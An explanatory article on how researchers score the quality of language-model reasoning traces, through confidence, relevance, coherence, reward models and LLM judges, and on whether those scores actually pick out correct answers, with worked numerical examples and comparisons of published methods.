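# Scoring the quality of AI reasoning: confidence, relevance, coherence and whether the scores track correct answers

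## What is being scored, and what would it mean for a score to track correctness?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually work through a hard problem in writing before they commit to an answer. Researchers call this writing a trace, or a chain of thought, and a response is a trace followed by a final answer. For years the standard practice was to grade only the answer. Researchers now also grade the trace, using automatic scores for qualities such as confidence, relevance and coherence. Developers use those scores to choose among several responses to a question, to filter training data and to reward models during training. Most of these uses assume that reasoning with better scores more often ends in the right answer. There are several ways to test this assumption, and they can give very different results.

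Suppose a baker fills 6 boxes with 4 rolls each, then sells 9 rolls, and the question is how many remain. The accepted answer, or reference answer, is 15. A careful response reads "6 × 4 = 24, and 24 − 9 = 15". A lucky response reads "6 × 4 = 25, and 25 − 9 = 15", with two mistakes that cancel. A careless response reads "6 × 4 = 24, and 24 − 9 = 16". Correctness depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer, so the careful and lucky responses are both correct, and the careless one is incorrect even though its first step is right.

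### Why score the trace

A check on the answer alone gives full marks to a response that reaches the right answer by luck. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, object on these grounds to the dominant way of training reasoning models, which rewards a model only if its final answer is correct. Such a reward reinforces traces that are right by luck and penalises sound ones that go wrong at the end. Their alternative, the Dimension-level Reward Model (DRM), adds up scores for confidence, relevance and coherence. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a single wrong step can also do harm outside training, even if the final answer is right, when people use traces for debugging or teaching, or when an AI agent acts on its steps by calling software tools.

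*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code, only work on problems for which somebody already has a solution or a test. Most of these checkers return a single pass or fail at the end of a trace that may be very long.

Uniform results are another problem for answer-only rewards. Common training methods sample a group of responses to one question and push the model towards those that beat the group's average. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every response equals the average, so the group provides no signal. Wang and colleagues observed that answer-only rewards become nearly constant when a model is too strong or too weak for its training set. A current model would solve the baker's problem every time, so the reward could not separate careful traces from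 lucky ones.

Models with equal accuracy can also differ in the graded quality of their reasoning. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, sampled 16 traces per problem from nine openly available models and had another language model grade some of the traces in which each model was most confident. Two of the nine models answered 63.6% of the problems correctly on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but their reasoning grades differed by 16.5 points out of 100.

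### Who or what does the scoring

A reward model is a neural network that has learned from labelled examples to give a number to another model's output. An outcome reward model gives one number to the whole response. Its builders typically take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with one that outputs a score r between 0 and 1, and train it on responses with a label y, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Training minimises

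−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

The loss for a score of 0.9 is about 0.11 if the response is correct and 2.30 if it is not, so training moves the score towards the probability of correctness. If the labels are based on the answer, the careful baker's response and the lucky baker's response get the same label, y.

A process reward model scores each step of a response, given the question and the steps before it. Liu and colleagues explain that its labels can mean two different things. Human annotators may mark whether each step is correct, or a program may generate many continuations from a step and record how often they reach the right answer. Annotators would mark "6 × 4 = 25" as wrong, but the program could give it a decent value if the continuations often correct the error. Comparing whole responses also requires combining the step scores into one number, commonly the last score, the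 lowest or the product. For a response with step scores of 0.2 and then 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.18.

An LLM judge is a general language model with a prompt that sets out written criteria. What else the prompt contains affects what the marks measure. Pathak and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the full response, the reference answer and a rubric, and asked for marks from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. On 500 samples, the marks had a respectable correlation of 0.73 with those of ten human annotators. But a judge that has the reference answer can mark down the careless response for answering 16 without following any of its steps, so agreement between such marks and correctness is weak evidence that the judge assessed the reasoning. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives only the question and the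 earlier steps when it marks a step, so later steps and the final answer can't influence the mark. Judges and reward models overlap, since some reward models write a critique before they output a number.

The remaining signals need no separate grader. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a confidence score summarises those probabilities over the trace, the answer or both. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called response probability, which multiplies the n token probabilities together and takes the n-th root. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.62. A high value means that the model gave high probabilities to the tokens it wrote, which may reflect sound arithmetic or merely stock phrasing. Stated confidence, where the model writes down how sure it is, is a separate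 signal and need not match the score computed from token probabilities.

### Where the dimensions came from

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists nine types of reasoning error, including arithmetic slips, repetition and missing steps. It introduces 18 measures to detect them, grouped into semantic alignment, semantic similarity, logical inference and language coherence. The measures were tested against errors, not final answers. The best measure for each dataset had a rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) of 0.79 to 1.00 when the researchers had planted the errors, but 0.54 to 0.82 when experts had marked errors in traces that models wrote. *ReCEval* (2023) added a measure of informativeness, which is how much a step raises the probability that a model gives to the answer. If the answer has probability 0.2 without the step and 0.8 with it, the step contributes log₂(0.8/0.2),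 or two bits. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorted the growing number of terms into four criteria. A step is grounded if it agrees with the question and the material supplied, valid if it contains no error, coherent if earlier steps supply what it needs, and useful if it contributes to the right answer.

In the baker's problem, "there are 7 boxes" is ungrounded and "6 × 4 = 25" is invalid. "Now subtract 9 from 24" is incoherent if no earlier step produced the 24. "24 is an even number" is true but lacks utility. Only utility is defined by reference to the right answer, so any link between the other three criteria and correctness is an empirical claim. Lee and Hockenmaier looked for such links in published results by comparing how well the same scorers did on different criteria. Scorers that were good at spotting invalid steps also tended to be good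 at spotting incoherent ones. Skill at spotting invalid steps was less closely correlated with skill at picking responses that have right answers (R² = 0.69). That correlation is still substantial, but a scorer could be good at one task and mediocre at the other.

Later work defines the criteria differently. Do and colleagues, drawing on the rubrics that mathematics teachers use, call a step relevant if it is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution, which combines groundedness with part of utility. They call a step coherent if it follows logically from the preceding steps, which covers much of what Lee and Hockenmaier call validity. Confidence is not one of Lee and Hockenmaier's four criteria. They list uncertainty as a way of measuring quality, alongside reward models and judges, so treating confidence as a dimension of good reasoning in its own right is a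 further assumption. Criteria with separate names may also not be measured separately. In Pathak and colleagues' study, the judge's marks for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, and only factuality was somewhat distinct.

### Ways to test whether a score tracks correctness

The most practical test is best-of-N selection, which samples N responses to each question, keeps the one with the highest score, and measures how often it is correct. The selection gain is the accuracy of the selected responses minus the accuracy of responses picked at random. This gain is hard to interpret without knowing its maximum, which is limited because the model sometimes produces no right answer to select. If random picks are right 60% of the time and 80% of questions have at least one right response among the N, the maximum gain is 20 percentage points, and a gain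 of 10 points is half of that. Questions on which all N responses are right, or all are wrong, contribute nothing to the gain.

Voting is a poorer test of whether scores track correctness, although many systems use scores to weight votes. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical set of five responses to a question, four of which share the same wrong answer. The right response scores 2 and each wrong one scores 1. The scores rank the responses perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2.

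A more direct measure is the chance that a right response outscores a wrong one to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues introduced it as within-question discrimination: take every pair of one right and one wrong response to the same question, and count the share in which the right one has the higher score. A coin toss gives 50%. Details of the counting matter more than one might expect. Their version pools the pairs, so with 30 samples a question with 15 right responses supplies 225 pairs and a question with a single right response supplies 29. It also gives no credit for ties. Zhou and colleagues give each question equal weight and count a tie as half, which makes their measure an average of per-question AUROC values. (AUROC is the standard name for the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one.)

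Researchers often correlate score with correctness over all responses at once, without grouping them by question. This can make a score look useful when it reflects only the difficulty of the question, not differences between traces. Suppose a model gets an easy question right in 3 of 4 responses, and all four receive a score of 0.9. It gets a hard question right in 1 of 4, and all four receive 0.3. Over the eight responses, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.5, which many papers would report as a success. But the four scores within each question are identical, so selecting by score is the same as picking at random, and the gain is zero.

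Choosing the highest-scored response can also give a right answer to both questions when the pooled correlation is negative. This happens if another score gives the easy question's right responses 0.5 and its wrong one 0.4, and gives the hard question's right response 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.8.

| Measure on the eight responses | Score that follows difficulty | Score that follows the trace |
|---|---|---|
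| Pooled correlation | 0.50 | −0.28 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Within-question AUROC (ties count half) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of the selected responses | 50% | 100% |
| Selection gain | 0 points | 50 points |

A confidence measure tested on real data behaved partly like the difficulty score. For five models on three mathematics and science benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues split the pooled AUROC into comparisons between responses to different questions and comparisons between responses to the same question. Their confidence measure was the gap in log-probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the response. A right response outscored a wrong one to a different question 80.1% of the time, but outscored a wrong one to the same question only 58.3% of the time. The pooled figure was 79.9%, close to the figure for different questions, because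 99.05% of all right–wrong pairs came from different questions. On a benchmark with many questions, the pooled figure is therefore barely affected by how well a score selects among responses to the same question. A score that follows difficulty can still be useful, for instance in deciding which questions deserve more samples.

A well-calibrated score can still have this problem. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the responses with confidence 0.8 are correct, and a score can achieve that by tracking only the difficulty of each question. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four ways of obtaining confidence for a weighted vote, over nine models and four datasets. Asking the model to state 0 or 1 gave the lowest calibration error (0.005), but its within-question discrimination was 52.2%, barely above chance. Weighting votes this way took 10% fewer samples than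 an unweighted vote to reach the same accuracy. Asking the same kind of question but using the probability of the token "1" gave a larger calibration error (0.030), but discrimination was 62.3% and the vote took 46% fewer samples. Ranking the methods by within-question discrimination matched their order of usefulness, though the comparison covered only four methods. In a related result, Liu and colleagues find that reward models' accuracy on the usual benchmarks is a poor predictor of their performance in tasks such as best-of-N selection.

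The coarsest test is correlation across models, which compares each model's average trace score with its accuracy. In Pathak and colleagues' comparison of nine models, the most accurate ranked seventh on reasoning and the eighth most accurate ranked second. They take these reversals as a sign that accuracy doesn't capture flawed reasoning. That may well be right, but the same reversals would appear if the judge preferred one family's way of writing, and the top two models on reasoning were both versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. A close match between the rankings would also be inconclusive, because stronger models could write tidier traces and get more answers right even if, on any single question, tidy traces were no more often correct than untidy ones.

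## How are confidence, relevance and coherence turned into one reward?

The Dimension-level Reward Model is a formula rather than a trained network. Wang and colleagues add up numbers from three existing models. The model that wrote the response supplies its token probabilities, a reranker with 8 billion parameters scores relevance, and a reward model with 70 billion parameters scores coherence.

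### Splitting the response

The formula works on four pieces of text. The model's input is a question Q and any additional material D, and its output is reasoning R and an answer A. If the task is to answer a question from search results, D is the retrieved documents. If the task is to choose the better of two chatbot replies, D is the pair of replies. Wang and colleagues computed DRM scores on one dataset of each kind: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and RewardBench 2, a set of reply comparisons. The baker's problem has no D, but they didn't have to handle such cases because they used mathematics problems only to test models after training.

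Separating R from A is easy because the prompt tells the model to put its reasoning and its answer between different tags. Unlike a process reward model, this method doesn't require dividing the reasoning into steps. However, each score covers the whole trace, so a low score doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

### Confidence: a mean plus a sum

If p is the probability that the model gave to a token when it wrote it, the confidence score is

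(1/|R|) Σ log p over the tokens of R + Σ log p over the tokens of A,

where |R| is the number of tokens in the reasoning. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so scores closer to zero mean more confidence.

Suppose the careful baker's reasoning has eight tokens, six with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.5. The logarithms add up to −2.02, and their mean is −0.25. If the answer "15" is a single token with probability 0.8, it contributes −0.22, and the total is −0.47.

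Wang and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the reasoning tokens so that a model isn't penalised for exploring. A sum would penalise long reasoning heavily. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the log-probabilities add up to −10.3 over 200 tokens and −20.5 over 400, while the mean is −0.05 in both cases. The confidence score draws on *PiCSAR* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which sums over the reasoning by default. Leang, Zhao and colleagues regard the resulting preference for short traces as an advantage. When they ranked Llama-3.1-8B's responses to competition mathematics problems by their score, the lowest-ranked averaged 65 sentences and were right 44% of the time, against 16 sentences and 53% for the highest-ranked. A version with a mean gave similar results, so the choice may matter less than the arithmetic suggests.

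One drawback of the mean is that it dilutes single errors, so an obvious error in the middle of a long trace can lower the score less than a slight drop in confidence in the answer. Suppose the lucky baker's trace is 200 tokens long and the model gave the wrong "25" a probability of only 0.01. That token lowers the mean by 0.023. If the probability of a one-token answer falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the score drops by 0.095, about four times as much.

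Wang and colleagues sum the log-probabilities of the answer tokens to encourage decisive output. This sum is the log-probability of the exact string the model wrote, and it falls with every extra token. If "15" is one token with probability 0.8 and "15 rolls are left" is four tokens with probability 0.9 each, the short answer contributes −0.22 and the long one −0.42, although every token in the long answer has a higher probability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) instead takes the mean probability of the answer tokens, which ranks the long answer higher, at 0.9 against 0.8.

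On RewardBench 2 this hardly matters, because the answer is always "1" or "2". But the HotpotQA prompt asks for "one or a few words", so a response that gives a person's full name could lose to an equally good one that gives only the surname.

### Relevance: three comparisons

The relevance score measures whether the reasoning follows from the question, whether it is close in meaning to the additional material, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe the first and third relations as entailment, meaning that one text must be true if another is. They treat all three as ranking tasks, score the reasoning on each, and combine the results, though they don't give the rule for this in their method section.

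The scorer is Qwen3-8B-Reranker, a model that ranks search results. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reranker receives an instruction, a query and a document, and answers "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the document fits the query. The score is the probability that the next token is "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has probability 0.72 and "no" has 0.08, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. This calculation reads the exponents in the published formula as log-probabilities.

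Zhang and colleagues trained the reranker on pairs labelled "yes" for a relevant document and "no" for an irrelevant one. Users can write their own instruction and so can ask about entailment, but a model that learned from relevance labels may still respond mainly to shared subject matter. If a trace concludes that 15 rolls remain but the answer that follows is 16, an entailment score should be close to zero because the trace contradicts the answer. A relevance score could easily be high, since both texts are about the same rolls.

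Even a perfect entailment scorer would miss a lot of bad reasoning. The careful, lucky and careless bakers all end their reasoning with the number they give as the answer, so in all three responses the answer follows from the reasoning's last line. Comparing the reasoning with the answer can catch a model that reasons its way to one answer and gives another, but not one that reasons badly and sticks to the result. A strict scorer that checks whether the reasoning follows from the question would also mark down good reasoning about factual questions, because such reasoning often brings in facts that the question doesn't contain.

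### Coherence: a general preference model

For coherence, Wang and colleagues give the question, the additional material and the reasoning to an outcome reward model, which scores the reasoning as if it were the whole response. The model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Multilingual, comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a paper by a different group, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025). In that paper, three to five annotators compared each pair of responses to the same prompt. They rated which was better overall, from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and did not score coherence separately.

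The reward model learned from these comparisons to output one number per response. In the basic form of the training loss, known as Bradley–Terry, the predicted chance that people prefer a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ is

1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Scores of 3 and 1 imply a chance of 88%, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Only differences between scores have meaning, so a score of 3 on its own doesn't show that a trace is coherent.

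DRM uses this model to score reasoning in English, although Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained this version only on their multilingual subset. That subset has 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages, none of which is English, and its annotators were told to penalise replies in the wrong language. The choice seems less odd given the results on RM-Bench, a test in which reward models have to rate a good response above a flawed one. The multilingual version scored 82.4% and its English counterpart 79.9%. The multilingual version was also much less affected by length. When the flawed response was the longer one, the share of pairs it judged correctly fell by 6.4 points, compared with 24.8 points for the English version.

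### Normalisation and the weighted sum

The three raw scores are on different scales. Wang and colleagues therefore normalise each dimension within the group of responses to the same question, which means subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A group had 20 responses when they built training sets in advance, and 16 when they computed rewards during training. The reward for response i is then

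reward_i = Σ_D w_D × (score_i,D − mean_D) / sd_D,

where D now stands for a dimension and w_D is its weight. The weights are 0.1 for confidence, 0.2 for relevance and 0.7 for coherence, which Wang and colleagues chose by trying out combinations on a validation set.

The following invented scores for the three bakers show how the formula works. The standard deviations are calculated with the three scores as the complete population.

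| Response | Raw confidence | Raw relevance | Raw coherence | Normalised, in the same order | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | −0.50 | 0.91 | 5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0.73 |
| Lucky | −0.40 | 0.92 | −1 | 0, 1.22, −1.22 | −0.61 |
| Careless | −0.30 | 0.90 | 2 | 1.22, −1.22, 0 | −0.12 |

The relevance scores are almost identical, but normalisation spreads them as far apart as the coherence scores. This is a weakness if all the responses to a question are about equally relevant, because the formula then makes what may be noise as large as a real difference. The relevance weight of 0.2 reduces the effect, but it stays the same whether or not the responses differ in relevance.

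The rewards in a group also add up to zero, so the best trace gets a positive reward even if all 16 are terrible, and some traces get negative rewards even if all are excellent. DRM can therefore rank the responses to a question, but it can't identify a question on which the model reasons badly throughout. However, normalisation stops the scores from merely following the difficulty of the question.

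### Do the names fit the measurements?

Wang and colleagues' introduction describes confidence as a measure of whether the reasoning stays faithful to the question and the supporting context. Their method section describes it as the model's certainty about its own output, which is what the formula computes. The two are related, because the model has the question and documents as input when it assigns probabilities, and it may well assign a lower probability to a statement that contradicts them. But a model can also be certain of an unfaithful statement. For example, if a retrieved document explains that a certain bakery counts 13 rolls to the dozen, a model that overlooks this and writes "a dozen is 12" could be almost certain of every token, and the statement would get a high confidence score.

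*CoRA* (2026), a method for training models on multiple-choice questions, scores confidence separately from how well the reasoning supports the answer. Confidence is the probability of the chosen option relative to the other options. The reward combines the two scores, then subtracts a penalty for any gap between them. The penalty is heavier when confidence is higher than support. For example, a response with confidence 0.95 and support 0.40 is penalized for a gap of 0.55. In DRM, higher confidence always raises the reward, however weak the reasoning is.

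A further objection applies to the answer part of DRM's confidence score, which is the probability of the answer given the reasoning. Leang and colleagues interpret this probability as a measure of whether the answer follows logically. But if the reasoning already contains the words "so 15 rolls remain", the model only has to copy the number, and it can do that with near-certainty whether the arithmetic is the careful baker's or the lucky baker's.

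The mismatch is larger for coherence. Wang and colleagues introduce it as a penalty for self-contradiction, then define it more broadly as logical consistency, fluency and overall quality. The broader definition is closer to what a model of general preferences can measure. Annotators probably did prefer responses that don't contradict themselves, but they also had other reasons for their choices, and the reward model combines them all into one number. A low score could mean a contradiction, clumsy prose or a wrong fact. This weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that DRM is easier to interpret than other reward models, because a reader can tell from the three scores which component lowered a trace's reward, but not what was wrong with the trace.

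The coherence score may also reward reasoning for reaching a conclusion that looks right. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but there are good grounds for inferring it. The 70-billion-parameter model is fairly good at telling right responses from wrong ones: it scored 82.4% on the mathematics section of RM-Bench and 69.4% on JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%. Leaving the answer A out of its input doesn't hide the conclusion, because traces usually include it. In one example that Wang and colleagues print, the reasoning ends with which of the two replies the model must choose. If the inference is right, part of any link between coherence and correctness comes from the scorer's assessment of the answer. Deleting the concluding sentences from the traces and measuring how much the link weakens would test this.

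When Wang and colleagues used DRM as a reward during reinforcement learning, they appended the reference answer to the reasoning so that the judge could assess it more accurately. For example, a trace that concludes with 16 looks inconsistent when followed by the reference answer 15. This may improve the training signal, but it makes the reward depend on reference answers, which DRM doesn't otherwise need.

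Training on labels for each dimension is a more direct way to make its score match its name. *Learning What Matters* (2026) does this for an image-and-text reward model with 21 separate outputs. Without the training signal for each dimension, the 21-output model still beat a single-output model but did worse than the full version. The labels therefore improved the model's judgements, although this doesn't prove that every output measures what its label describes. DRM avoids the expense of such labels by using ready-made components, but its scores depend on what those components learned to measure.

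### Computed scores and written rubrics

A researcher can also define coherence in a written rubric and ask an LLM judge for a mark from 1 to 5, as Pathak and colleagues did, instead of finding a model whose output resembles coherence. The criterion can be as specific as the researcher likes, for example "deduct a mark if a step uses a number that no earlier step produced". The judge can also explain its mark and quote the faulty step, which none of DRM's components can do.

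The marks also have a more stable meaning. If the rubric defines 5 as reasoning without errors, a judge can give a 5 to every response to a question, or to none of them. But coarse marks are poor at ranking. With 16 responses and five possible marks, at least four responses must share a mark. Wang and colleagues' own check on reasoning quality is even coarser. They told GPT-4o that the final answer was correct and asked it to choose 0 if the reasoning contained any flaw and 1 if it didn't, so a misplaced word and an invalid argument could both get a 0.

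Token probabilities contain information that a judge can't get from the text. Two models may write the same sentence, one with near-certainty and the other with a different number almost as likely. The confidence score can separate them, but a judge that reads only the text has to give both the same mark.

Computed scores also take far less compute. Wang, Zeng and colleagues compared their ordinary reward models with versions that write a critique before giving a score, as an LLM judge often does. The best critique-writing model scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, against 82.4% for the best ordinary one, but used more than 100 times as much compute per judgement. They consider critique-writing models impractical for most training, where a reward model must score a very large number of responses, but reasonable for small evaluations.

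A rubric doesn't guarantee that each mark measures what it is named for, either. In Pathak and colleagues' study, three of the four marks were closely correlated. The judge may have based all three on one overall impression, or the traces may have been good or bad in all three respects at once. One could test this by adding a single kind of error to otherwise sound traces and checking whether only the matching mark falls. The same test would work for DRM's three scores.

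## Does a model's confidence point to right answers or to sound reasoning?

DRM's confidence score is one of several that researchers compute from a model's own output, without a reference answer or a separate grader. Researchers have mostly tested whether these scores track correct answers. Fewer have examined whether a model's most confident traces are also its best reasoned, and the results vary widely between models.

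### Ways to compute confidence

The basic measure of confidence is the mean log-probability of the tokens in a response. DRM applies it to the reasoning alone. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, is e raised to the negative of this mean, so the response with the lowest perplexity is also the one with the highest mean log-probability.

Pathak and colleagues average the probabilities of only the least probable 10% of tokens, because a mean over the whole trace can hide a few doubtful ones. If a 20-token trace has 18 tokens with probability 0.95 and two with 0.3, its score is 0.3. Raising the two doubtful tokens to 0.6 doubles the score, but moves the mean log-probability only from −0.17 to −0.10. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores passages instead of single tokens. It averages confidence over a sliding window of, say, 2,048 tokens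 and scores the trace by its least confident 10% of windows. It also tests a score that uses only the last 2,048 tokens, which contain the conclusion.

Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, also takes into account the tokens that the model didn't write. It is

−(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. The score is zero if every token is equally likely, and it grows as the distribution moves away from that. It can behave oddly, though. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives "15" a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each has a self-certainty of 2.08. A model that is torn between "15" and "16", at 0.5 and 0.498, and gives the other two 0.001 each has a higher one, 2.42. The score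 depends heavily on how thoroughly the model has ruled out the unlikely tokens, and much less on how far the top token is ahead.

PiCSAR, the method of Leang and colleagues, adds two log-probabilities:

log p(r | x) + log p(y | a, r, x),

where x is the question, r the reasoning, y the answer and a an extra instruction to output the final answer. Without the instruction, the probability of "15" would also depend on what else the model might have written at that point, such as another sentence of reasoning.

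Agreement among samples needs no token probabilities, so it also works with models whose providers don't release them. The score of response i is the share of the k responses that give the same answer:

(1/k) Σⱼ 1[answer j = answer i].

If 11 of 16 responses say that 15 rolls remain, each of those 11 has an agreement score of 0.69. Picking the response with the highest agreement is a majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency. The score doesn't depend on the reasoning trace, so a response that reasons carefully and one that reaches the same answer by luck get the same score.

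### How well confidence predicts correctness

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals using five reasoning models on one science and three mathematics benchmarks. The measure was within-question AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level. The table gives averages and ranges over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked to judge its own answer.

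| Signal | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix consistency | 0.69 | 0.54–0.80 |
| Confidence over the end of the trace | 0.57 | 0.35–0.76 |
| P(True) | 0.57 | 0.44–0.72 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.53 | 0.44–0.61 |
| Self-certainty | 0.51 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Least confident 10% of windows | 0.49 | 0.33–0.64 |

The results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. For Ministral-3-14B, self-certainty and both window scores were below 0.5 on every benchmark, so picking its most confident response would usually be worse than picking at random. Without that model, the average for self-certainty rises to 0.55.

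Iwase and colleagues propose a form of agreement called prefix consistency. The method cuts a trace off after three quarters of its length, has the model write a new ending, and checks whether the answer stays the same. On the science benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its right answers and only 22% of its wrong ones. The extra endings use more tokens, but weighting votes by prefix consistency still reached the best accuracy of an ordinary majority vote with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

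Zhou and colleagues report somewhat better figures for self-certainty, averaging 0.615 over five models and three benchmarks. The choice of models probably explains the difference, because the two studies nearly agree on the one model they share, GPT-OSS-20B (0.53 and 0.54). The log-probability of the most likely token, which is similar to the mean in DRM's formula, averaged only 0.528. This suggests that DRM's confidence score may be a poor way to choose between responses, although Zhou and colleagues didn't test DRM itself.

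All four of Zhou and colleagues' measures, not only the log-probability gap, tracked how hard a question was more closely than which answers to the same question were correct. Part of the difference comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. When they removed those questions, their best measure's accuracy at ranking questions by difficulty fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Its accuracy at separating right from wrong answers to the same question was 0.615, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

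Confidence in the first 1,000 tokens indicates how hard a question is for the model, but barely predicts whether a particular response will be right. Confidence near the end is a better predictor of correctness, and confidence in the answer tokens alone gave 0.633. Zhou and colleagues used the first part of the trace to decide how many responses to sample and the last 500 tokens to weight the votes. This method was 79.5% accurate, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and used 82% fewer tokens.

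Confidence also depends on the kind of text. In all five models, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher average confidence than words. The most likely token had an average log-probability of −0.02 where the model wrote digits and −0.26 where it wrote words. A trace full of equations can therefore outscore an equally good one written mostly in prose. When Zhou and colleagues gave digits, symbols, punctuation and words equal weight, the score separated right from wrong responses slightly better in four of the five models.

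#### Selection and voting

Leang and colleagues split Llama-3.1-8B's responses on MATH500 at the median of each part of the PiCSAR score, confidence in the reasoning and confidence in the answer. Accuracy was 71.7% when both were high, 62.2% when only reasoning confidence was high, 39.0% when only answer confidence was high, and 31.6% when both were low. They conclude that reasoning confidence is the stronger predictor. But the split pools responses to all questions. If hard questions lead to longer traces, which lower reasoning confidence, much of this pattern could reflect difficulty alone.

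PiCSAR's selection results avoid this problem. With six responses per question from three reasoning models, choosing a response by its PiCSAR score beat the average response in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain was 3.9 percentage points, about a quarter of the 16.2 points a perfect selector would have gained. The largest gains, of 10 to 12 points, were on AIME, which has 30 problems a year, so 10 points is three problems.

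It is less clear whether confidence picks right answers better than agreement between responses does. PiCSAR usually did better than a majority vote, but the vote in that study looks weak. With six samples from Llama-3.1-8B, the vote scored 46.3% on MATH500, below the roughly 50% that the model reached with a single response. Voting worked much better when Kang and colleagues tested the same model on the full MATH test set. With 64 samples, the first usable response was right 49.1% of the time, the response with the highest self-certainty 56.7%, and the majority answer 63.4%. They also tried a weighted vote, in which they ranked the N responses by self-certainty and gave the response at rank r a weight of (N − r + 1)^1.2. This scored 64.1%, so adding confidence to the majority vote gained only 0.7 percentage points.

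Fu and colleagues also found that weighting votes by average confidence over the whole trace changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points across four mathematics competitions and three models. Stricter filtering had larger effects, but in both directions. When they kept only the 10% of traces with the most confident endings on one competition, HMMT 2025, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.9% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% for GPT-OSS-120B. A filter this strict works well if more confident traces are more often right, but if the model is confidently wrong, it removes most of the votes for other answers.

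Agreement can also be a weak predictor of correctness on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, the differences could easily be noise. Combining signals seems to help. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), agreement and stated confidence together predicted correctness better than either did alone.

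### Are confident traces better reasoned?

A score could pick out right answers and still rank badly reasoned traces highly. Pathak and colleagues tested this on nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Qwen, Phi, LLaMA and Gemma families. They used four math benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH500, SVAMP and AQuA) as well as GPQA and CommonsenseQA. For each model and benchmark, they pooled the 16 traces per problem, ranked them by the average probability of their least probable tokens, and kept the most confident 10%.

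GPT-4o-mini then graded a random sample of 50 of these traces on the rubric's four criteria. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average of these marks across the four criteria and then across the traces, after rescaling them from 1-to-5 to 0-to-1. On a 100-point scale, a trace with marks of 2, 1, 1 and 5 gets 31.

The correlation of 0.73 comes from a check in which human annotators marked traces without seeing the judge's marks, and 78% of their marks were within one point of the judge's. Each trace went to only one annotator, so the check doesn't show how closely people agree with each other, which would be the natural benchmark for the judge. Both the annotators and the judge saw the reference answer. If this biased them in the same way, you couldn't tell from the correlation.

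#### Two opposite patterns

In some models, reasoning quality rises with confidence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 85.7 on the most confident half of its traces and 88.5 on the most confident tenth. In Phi-4-Reasoning, quality falls as confidence rises, from 81.5 on the most confident half to 69.7 on the most confident tenth.

The filter also accounts for the 16.5-point gap between the two models that tied at 63.6% on MATH500. Among their most confident traces, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 94.0 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 77.5. In a random sample of all their traces, Qwen2.5-Math scored higher, at 79.5 to the DeepSeek model's 74.8. The gap therefore reflects which traces each model is confident in rather than how well it reasons on average.

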